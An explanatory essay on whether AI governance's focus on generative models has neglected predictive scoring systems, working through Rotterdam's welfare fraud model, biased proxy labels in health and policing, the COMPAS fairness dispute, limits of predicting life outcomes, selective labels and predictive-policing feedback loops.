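# Has the Governance Focus on Generative Models Neglected Classification and Prediction Systems?

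## What classification and prediction systems are, and what the charge of neglect says

Two different kinds of software are called artificial intelligence. Classification and prediction systems produce a label, a match or a score for a person, a face, an insurance claim or a military target. Generative models produce text, images or sound on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the argument about regulating AI has concerned chatbots and the models behind them. Critics say that governments and researchers have neglected classification and prediction systems as a result.

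Rotterdam used a sorting system from 2017 to 2021 to find welfare fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model, which the city had built with the consulting firm Accenture. The model used 315 facts about each recipient, including age, language skills, marital status and caseworkers' remarks, to produce a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by score and referred people in the top 10 percent for investigation, about 1,000 of them in an average year. Few of these people knew that the system existed. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot how to appeal a benefit cut starts the exchange, reads the answer and can ignore it. The answer may be wrong, and following it may be harmful, but it doesn't come from an official who can stop a payment.

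### From a score to a decision

Rotterdam used supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit the known answers to past cases. The city trained its model on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023), and each was labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

The algorithm built 500 decision trees from these cases. Each tree is a chain of up to nine yes-or-no tests on a person's characteristics that ends in a value. The algorithm built each new tree to correct the errors of the trees before it, then added up the values and scaled the total into a score. The model learned from the old investigations how many days at an address should count as suspicious, along with other such patterns, so nobody at the city had to write rules for them.

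To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. The textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* gives 0.5 as a common choice. Rotterdam flagged the highest-scoring tenth, so the number of people it flagged depended on that cut-off, not on how much fraud there was.

Every case then ends in one of four ways. Internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained put the model at only 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 recipients have broken the rules and the city flags 1,000. A random draw would catch about 50 rule-breakers. A model half as good again would catch 75:

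| | Broke the rules | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 (true positives) | 925 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 425 (false negatives) | 8,575 (true negatives) |

The base rate is the share of all cases that truly belong to the category sought, here 500 in 10,000, or 5 percent. The true positive rate is the share of rule-breakers whom the system catches: 75 of 500, or 15 percent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it wrongly flags: 925 of 9,500, or just under 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people who did break the rules: 75 of 1,000, or 7.5 percent. One formula ties the four together:

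precision = (base rate × true positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

In this example, the system flags fewer than one in ten innocent people as suspicious, yet more than nine in ten of the people it flags are innocent. Both figures are accurate, so a vendor can quote the first and a critic the second.

Lowering the threshold flags more rule-breakers but also more innocent people. Engineers plot this trade-off as a curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Random selection gives a straight diagonal line, and Rotterdam's curve ran only slightly above that line. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the curve for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing".

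### Predictive and generative

Statisticians had a use for the word "generative" long before chatbots. Write X for the input and Y for the label. A discriminative model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of the label given the input, directly. Rotterdam's model was of this kind: it estimated the probability of fraud given 315 facts. The generative approach, as a University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture sets it out, is to estimate P(Y), how common each label is, and P(X | Y), what inputs with that label look like. Bayes' rule then gives the answer:

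P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y) ÷ P(X)

A discriminative spam filter learns what distinguishes spam from ordinary mail. A generative filter models each kind of mail separately and labels a new message by which model fits it better. These models can also generate new messages, which connects them to today's generative models. A language model, for example, estimates the probability of each possible next word given the words so far, draws one, and repeats.

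The mathematical distinction between discriminative and generative models does not separate systems that classify from systems that write. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares a discriminative and a generative way to build a classifier. The discriminative method ends with fewer errors when data are plentiful, but the generative method can reach its own, higher error level much faster.

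Policy writers usually distinguish predictive from generative models by purpose. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) defines a predictive model as one that developers build for a particular task, almost always by supervised learning. A generative model learns by self-supervision, in which the training process hides words in ordinary text and adjusts the model until it fills the gaps well. Developers don't have to choose a further task in advance, so they may not know how customers will use the model.

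Some products fall on both sides of this line. Wang and colleagues note that generative models are already used in hiring, lending and housing decisions, and they still call a model generative after it has been adapted to make predictions. That makes sense when deciding how to test the model, but an applicant it rejects has the same complaint as one rejected by an older scoring tool. It therefore helps to classify the whole system rather than the model inside it. A product built to rank job applicants is a predictive system, even if a general-purpose model (one able to do many different tasks) computes the ranking. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly treats institutional predictions as one subject, whatever technique produces them.

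Face recognition is a predictive system in this sense, with the same structure as a fraud score, although it doesn't forecast anything. Its developers train it on pairs of photographs labelled by whether both show the same person, as AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book* explains. In use, it computes how similar two faces are and counts them as a match if the similarity is above a threshold. A false positive is a match to the wrong person.

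The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the 2019 talk *How to recognize AI snake oil*, separated face recognition, which he put under "perception" with speech transcription, from the prediction of social outcomes such as crime or job performance. More data and computing power bring real progress in face recognition because there is already a fact about whether two photographs show the same person, whereas whether a defendant will reoffend is not yet a fact when the tool computes its score. The difference matters for governance because accuracy does not remove the objection to face recognition. In a talk reported in Murray's *How to spot real value in AI*, Narayanan said that mass surveillance with face recognition "now works really, really well", and that is part of what makes it harmful.

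### Governance before ChatGPT

Predictive systems were the main subject of AI governance until late 2022, and much of the law that applied to them was older than machine learning. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Employment law forbids selection tests that screen out a protected group without a business need. These rules apply to the decision itself, so they cover decisions based on a score. Wang and colleagues describe how regulators applied such sector rules to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. In 2021, New York City added a rule for the software itself, requiring a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

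Europe addressed automated decisions through data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when the effects are legal or similarly serious. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. The word "solely" narrows it considerably, because a system can fall outside the rule if an official truly weighs its score before deciding.

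Some American cities went further on face recognition. San Francisco barred its police and other departments from using it in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020.

Two broader documents followed, both meant to cover the whole field. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted systems by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight for a list of high-risk ones, including hiring, credit scoring, access to benefits, policing and border control. Its main rule for chatbots was that people be told they were dealing with a machine. Legislators later added a separate category for general-purpose models. In October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for notice,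 explanation and protection from algorithmic discrimination in automated systems in every sector.

Neither document was binding at that point, since one was a draft and the other was advice. Predictive systems had most of the attention in 2022 but few binding rules written specifically for them, and any claim of decline has to start from that rather low base.

### The charge

The charge became prominent in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that more than 100 civil society organisations, trade unions and experts had signed an open letter objecting to a focus on the remote risks of "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They wanted the agenda to include harms caused mostly by predictive systems: dismissal by algorithm,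 unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that if international governance covered only extreme risks, every existing AI system would in practice fall outside it.

The best-known academic version comes from Narayanan and a Princeton colleague, Sayash Kapoor. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they imagine a world whose only word for transport is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the term "AI" causes the same confusion when it covers both ChatGPT and a bank's loan software, which differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. In Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil* interview, Narayanan applied this point to policy, saying that policymakers mainly worry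 about generative AI, while predictive AI has by far the greater effect on people's lives.

They distrust predictive AI for reasons beyond bias. They write that three defendants with the same age, record and family history would get the same score, even if one is remorseful, another was wrongly arrested and the third means to offend again. In a 2019 talk, Narayanan described a research competition in which 457 researchers had about 13,000 facts per family to predict how children's lives would turn out. The best models hardly beat a linear formula with four variables. He also cited COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, which uses 137 features and was right about 65 percent of the time. A formula using only age and number of prior offences was right 67 percent of the time.

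These results show that complicated models predict people's futures little better than simple ones do. They do not quite show that prediction is worthless, and according to the notes to the same talk, simple formulas often beat human experts. The book's statement that predictive AI "often does not work at all" is stronger than this evidence supports.

"Neglect" can mean at least four things, and they can be true or false separately.

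- Work on predictive systems shrank. Counts of papers, grants, staff, audits and investigations before and after 2022 would bear on this, provided that they are absolute numbers.
- Their share of the work shrank. This needs the same counts with a total to divide by. If papers on predictive systems rose from 100 to 150 a year while papers on generative models rose from 10 to 850, the predictive share would fall from 91 percent to 15 although the work had grown by half.
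- Binding duties on them came later or were weaker. The evidence lies in legal texts: the dates on which duties start, the penalties, the exemptions and any postponement, such as the EU's delay of its high-risk duties in 2026. The answer depends partly on whether one counts older credit, employment and data-protection law.
- The newer tools do not fit them. To check this, one can take a known failure, such as Rotterdam's fraud score, and ask whether a test or rule designed for general-purpose models would have caught it.

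A falling share is the easiest of these to establish, but it is the weakest evidence of harm. A new subject lowers the share of all the older ones, even if nobody stops working on them. To show that generative models drew effort away, one would want evidence that researchers, money or parliamentary time moved.

### The answers

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction defended the summit's scope by arguing that misuse of powerful models and loss of control over them needed an urgent international conversation, while bias and discrimination were best left to existing international processes and national ones. This division of labour is justified only if those processes dealt with bias and discrimination effectively. Opinion at Bletchley varied, and the government's account of the talks records suggestions that wider societal risks might be an urgent threat to democracy, human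 rights and equality.

Others argue that the priority given to generative models is justified. Wang and colleagues, who do not object to regulating predictive systems, regard catastrophic harm, such as help with building a biological weapon, as a problem that generative AI raises and predictive AI does not. In their view, waiting for such harm before writing rules would be reckless. They accept rules aimed at the technology itself where the danger is severe and plausible and ordinary use-based rules cannot deal with it. They also argue that regulators built their tools for predictive AI and that those tools fit generative models badly. On that view, some of the attention to generative models since 2022 has been catching up.

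In *Taming generative AI*, the corporate lawyer Pranav Rai argues that generative AI should come first because it is the only AI most organisations use at scale. Narayanan says nearly the reverse, that predictive AI is the kind "actually widely deployed". Both can be right, since Rai is counting employees who type into a chatbot and Narayanan is thinking of the people institutions make decisions about. A single welfare agency with one model adds almost nothing to Rai's count but tens of thousands of people to Narayanan's.

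Another reply to the charge of neglect is that predictive systems already had rules. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticize the general habit behind this reply. They argue that the US government keeps relying on laws written for other purposes and industries, and that these shortcuts pile up like hasty fixes in old software. They are writing about the current race to regulate frontier AI, but their objection also applies to some predictive systems more than others. American credit law entitles a rejected borrower to a reason for the refusal, for example, but it doesn't help someone whom a police camera has matched to the wrong face.

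## How scores go wrong through proxy labels, rare events and unequal error rates

Rotterdam's fraud model failed because it ranked people little better than chance. But a model that performs well statistically can still lead to bad decisions. Its training label may measure the wrong thing, or the event it predicts may be so rare that most of its flags are false. Its errors may also fall more heavily on one group than on another. Some outcomes are barely predictable from any data, and a model that works in one place may work badly in another.

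### Cost in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind. Unusually for outside researchers, the team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity its developer had trained it to predict, and the patients' later health records.

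The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

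The algorithm did not use race, but the label it was trained to predict introduced a bias. Its developer wanted to predict who would need care, but need is hard to measure, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs. Cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one of interest. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. They suggest barriers to getting care, distrust and discrimination as reasons. An accurate forecast of cost therefore makes a Black patient look healthier than an equally sick white patient, and the algorithm would have passed an audit that compared its forecasts with actual costs.

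To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three models of their own using the same data and method, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
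| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the last, even though all three labels are defensible and all three models predict reasonably well.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, without any change to the rest of the model. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that New York's regulators called on the company Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the findings.

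Later work has made this kind of fault easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity that can pick the least biased of several candidate labels. On the health-cost problem it needed only 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the data. However, it can compare only recorded labels, and the best of those may still be poor. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that people with worse access to doctors are also underdiagnosed. A count of diagnosed conditions reflects need more closely than cost does, but it may still miss some illness in the patients whose needs the cost label understated.

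### Arrest in place of crime

Criminal justice has no comparable second label. Tools that forecast reoffending learn from arrests, because nobody has a record of all the crimes people commit. Suppose that 30 percent of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group but 50 percent in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 24 and 15 percent. A model that reproduces those rates will rate the first group as 60 percent riskier, and a bias test that uses the same records will not detect the error. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) warns that a tool can look fair as a predictor of rearrest but be unfair as a predictor of reoffending. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024), most research on bias in these tools still treats arrests as an unbiased measure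 of crime.

Adding a feature to a risk score can make it worse when the score is trained on a proxy label. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the example of two defendants with three past arrests each, one from a heavily policed area and one from an area that police seldom visit. The second has probably committed more crimes, but the first is likelier to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore treat the heavily policed address as a sign of danger, although among people with the same record it is a sign of less offending. The paper recommends leaving out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, its correlation with the proxy has the opposite sign to its correlation with the true outcome. Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the arrest data don't provide.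 *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends the more modest check of repeating the evaluation under several plausible assumptions about how arrests relate to offences, to see whether the conclusion holds.

### Rare events

A correct label does not prevent false alarms when the event is rare. An insurer might have 100,000 claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent, and a model that catches 80 percent of the frauds but also flags 5 percent of the honest claims.

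| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 |

The insurer flags 5,750 claims, and 800 of them are fraudulent, so precision is about 14 percent. Roughly six of every seven people it investigates have done nothing wrong. This happens because honest claims outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5 percent of the honest claims produces more flags than catching 80 percent of the frauds. The same model would have a precision of 64 percent if 10 percent of claims were fraudulent, and below 2 percent if 0.1 percent were. The same arithmetic applies when police search for one face among millions of photographs.

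Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. This model classifies 94.9 percent of claims correctly, but a model that never flagged a claim would classify 99 percent correctly and catch no fraud.

The insurer faces the same trade-off as Rotterdam when it moves the threshold. The top and bottom rows below show invented but typical results for a stricter and a looser setting of the same model:

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
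|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| Middle | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Loose | 950 | 50 | 19,800 | 5% |

For each extra fraud it catches, the insurer flags about 13 more honest claimants when it moves from the strict threshold to the middle one, and 99 more when it moves from the middle to the loose one. The choice of threshold depends on how much the insurer loses to a missed fraud and how much an investigation harms an innocent person. The insurer bears the loss itself but may hardly notice the harm to the claimant.

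Hospitals ran into this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. An outside check of 38,455 hospitalizations then found that the model caught a third of sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. Those rates imply that about 7 percent of the hospitalizations involved sepsis, so a patient with an alert was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. The hospitals had not recognized how poor the results were. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a false alarm rate from a single case.

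### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about unequal errors concerns COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated scores above 4 as flags. The percentages below follow from its tables for defendants with two years of records. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the system misses.

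| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: flagged among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: rated low among those who did | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: reoffended among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that COMPAS was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row in response. About six in ten defendants rated higher-risk in either group reoffended, so the rating meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Other researchers defended COMPAS by citing a closely related measure, calibration, which requires that the same share of each group reoffends at each score.

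Neither side had its central numbers badly wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) did find an error in the newsroom's dataset, which kept some reoffenders with less than two years of follow-up but dropped comparable people who had not reoffended. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error changes precision but barely affects the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among people who did. Some critics also thought a cut-off of 4 was too low, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) repeated the comparison with a cut-off of 7 and still found the imbalance.

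### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova explained the dispute with one equation, which holds for any system that flags people:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. This is the formula relating precision to the base rate from the Rotterdam example, solved for the false positive rate, with the true positive rate written as 1 − FNR.

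Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 350 of them, and for its precision to be 0.6 it must also flag about 233 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 47 percent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 20 percent. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the tool has the same precision and false negative rate in both.

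So a tool cannot have equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates in two groups with different base rates, unless it makes no mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. If the scores are calibrated, reoffenders and non-reoffenders cannot both have the same average score across the two groups, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

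The theorem allows any one of these kinds of equality, and some pairs of them. The tool in the example could keep its precision of 0.6 and lower the first group's false positive rate to 20 percent, but it would then miss 70 percent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 30 percent of the other group's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that setting a separate threshold for each group can make the error rates equal. But two defendants with the same score may then be treated differently because of their group.

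Moving a threshold trades false positives against false negatives, but a better model can reduce both. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes this point against a common reading of the COMPAS debate, that fewer false positives must mean more false negatives.

### Replies to the theorem

Some philosophers deny that the false positive gap was unfair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, though it declines to call COMPAS fair. A thought experiment with ProPublica's figures supports part of this argument. Suppose the county had arrested 1,000 more Black residents who posed no risk, and COMPAS had rated them all low. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45 to 29 percent, even though nobody COMPAS flagged would be better off and 1,000 more people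 would have been arrested.

A gap in false positive rates can lead to unequal penalties even when precision is equal across groups. Chouldechova considered a simple policy under which flagged defendants receive a heavier penalty. The average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who did not reoffend is then the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's gap of 21 points and a hypothetical extra penalty of 12 months, the average difference is more than two and a half months.

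Other replies accept the criteria but doubt that exact equality is the right goal. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that many models can meet seemingly incompatible criteria at once if the requirements are slightly relaxed. The slack needed depends on the base rates. If COMPAS had made errors at its overall rates in both groups (32 percent false positives and 37 percent false negatives), its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, would have been about 67 percent for Black defendants and 56 percent for white ones. Some courts might accept that 11-point gap, but it is more than a slight relaxation of equal precision.

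Mathematicians are still working out when calibration and balance conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) constructs an imperfect predictor that is calibrated within groups and balanced between them even though the groups' average outcomes differ, so the conflict does not arise in every prediction problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) is less encouraging for developers who hope to solve the problem by scrubbing their data. It shows that when base rates differ, removing every trace of group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything useful for prediction.

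Choosing between the criteria is a moral decision, which is easy to miss in a technical report. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that the mathematical framing hid from the people with the most at stake a disagreement about what fairness means. The framing also obscured the use of arrests to stand for reoffending. Every row of the COMPAS table counts arrests, including the base rates of 51 and 39 percent that made the conflict unavoidable. If police are more likely to arrest Black reoffenders than white ones, the true base rates are closer together than the table shows, and both ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring fairness against a skewed record.

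### How much of a life is predictable

Good labels and fair thresholds are of little use if the outcome cannot be predicted. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, the research competition that Narayanan cited in his 2019 talk. Its organizers, led by the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik, used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Competitors received data collected from birth to age 9 and, for half the families, six outcomes from age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, and whether the household had experienced material hardship, an eviction, a layoff or job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for families whose answers the organizers had withheld.

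Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported the results of 160 teams in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They scored entries by R², which is 0 for a model no better than guessing the average for everybody and 1 for a perfect model. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that squared errors were a fifth smaller than when guessing the average, so the typical error shrank by only about 11 percent. The four-variable formula that nearly matched these entries used variables picked by an expert.

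Roughly 2,100 families is a small training set for nearly 13,000 variables, and larger datasets might allow better predictions. But Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same study for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

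*AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* extends the criticism from research to products. It reports a study, conducted with two colleagues, that found 47 real applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour. The team picked the eight most consequential and found that all seven published criticisms it checked applied to every one. The team wants developers to bear the burden of proof and offers 27 questions for challenging a new product. Because the study surveyed arguments and did not measure the eight systems' error rates, it supports suspicion of the whole category more than a verdict on any one product.

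Some outcomes are much easier to predict. In the health study, the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted costs accounted for 16.5 percent of actual costs, more than five times their share. COMPAS falls in between. ProPublica's reporters found that people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low ones, so the score is informative. Yet it ranked a defendant who reoffended above one who did not only about 64 percent of the time, and only 20 percent of its predictions of violent crime came true. That may be enough to decide who gets a call from a social worker, but it is a weak basis for keeping a particular person in jail.

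### A new place or a later year

Developers usually test a model on cases from the same source as its training data. Buyers then use it on different people, in other places and in later years. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift, and it can cause harm.

Sometimes only the base rate changes. If the insurer above moved its model to a region where 0.5 percent of claims are fraudulent, and the model still caught 80 percent of frauds and flagged 5 percent of honest claims, precision would fall from 14 to about 7 percent. In other cases the link between the inputs and the outcome changes too. For example, one hospital may order a blood test only for patients who already look ill, while another orders it for everyone. The same entry in the records then means something different at each hospital, and a model's error rates get worse when it is moved from one to the other.

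Epic reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, and a coin toss would give 0.5. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an outside check that found a figure of 0.63, so the model lost about half or more of its advantage over chance. Some of the drop may come from different ways of counting sepsis cases, and the comparison cannot separate that effect from the change of hospital.

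COMPAS lost less accuracy when ProPublica tested it in Broward County. It ranked two defendants correctly 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in Northpointe's own validation study. People with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as those with low scores, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's data. Clerical errors may explain part of this drop too. ProPublica estimated that it had matched nearly 4 percent of people to the wrong criminal record, which would make any score look less accurate.

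Methods for correcting bias may also not suit every population, a concern Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) raise in *Whose fairness?*. They examined 692 publications on AI bias and found that researchers in the United States were first authors of 58 percent of the work on general fairness methods, which specialists in medicine and other fields then borrow. However, they only counted papers and did not test the methods abroad.

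## What happens when people and institutions act on scores

A test on old data measures how often a model was right about past cases. Once a bank, court or police force acts on the scores, its decisions determine which outcomes it observes and sometimes change those outcomes. Staff may also follow a score they should have questioned, or ignore a good one.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, and developers can train and test a model only on those cases.

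Suppose 200 people with irregular incomes apply to a bank. Loan officers approve 50 of them, mostly people who show good savings at the interview, but nobody enters the savings in the database. Three of the 50 default, or 6 percent. Of the 150 people the officers turn away, 45 would have defaulted. The true default rate for applicants with irregular incomes is 48 in 200, or 24 percent, but a model trained on the bank's records will estimate it at 6 percent, and testing the model on the same records won't reveal the error. If the bank then replaces its officers with the model, it will lend to many people whom the officers would have had good reason to refuse. A bank can also make the opposite error, because if it has always refused a certain kind of customer, it has no repayment records that could show those customers were creditworthy.

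This happens with real credit models. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated both accuracy and fairness for the whole pool. Lenders try to estimate the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from approved applicants, a practice known as "reject inference" (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). That would fail in the example because the database does not record the savings that separate good risks from bad ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the officers knew. For instance, if officers refuse every applicant of some kind, the bank has no similar borrowers to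 extrapolate from.

The same gap affects medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing, according to the literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024). *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) suggests that the gap may also push judges and lenders towards harsh choices. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

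### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police records contain crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover on patrol. Which crimes officers discover depends on where they go, so a system that directs patrols can create a feedback loop, in which its outputs change the data it later learns from.

Consider a police force with two districts and 1,000 patrols a month. A patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11 percent chance in district B. The force splits its patrols evenly in the first month. After that it divides them in proportion to the crimes its officers discovered the month before. On average, this happens:

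| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

The split in month 2 is correct, because B has 52.4 percent of the crime and gets 524 patrols. But officers then find 58 crimes in B and 48 in A, a wider gap than the crime rates justify, because B now has more patrols as well as slightly more crime. The force treats the whole gap as a difference in crime and moves more patrols to B. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10 percent every month. After four years, A has hardly any police, though it still has almost as much crime as B.

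*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved a general version of this result. With crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, its model eventually sends every patrol to the second district. A force that keeps all its old records, as in the simplest version of the model, drifts much more slowly than the one in the table. If the two crime rates are equal, the force never discovers that they are. If its records start with 60 incidents in one district and 40 in the other, it will probably keep patrolling in roughly those proportions, and what its officers find will seem to justify the split.

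Ensign and colleagues built on a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), summarized in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police forces, on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When they added the extra crimes that officers would find there, the algorithm picked the same places more and more often. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* adds that this would happen even if the initial data were representative.

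PredPol told its critics that its algorithm uses no data on race, according to The Markup (2021). This does not answer the objection, since the loop needs only counts of crimes by place. A better defence, which The Markup also noted, is that the Oakland study used no forecasts the company had made for a police force. The study demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure what happened in any city.

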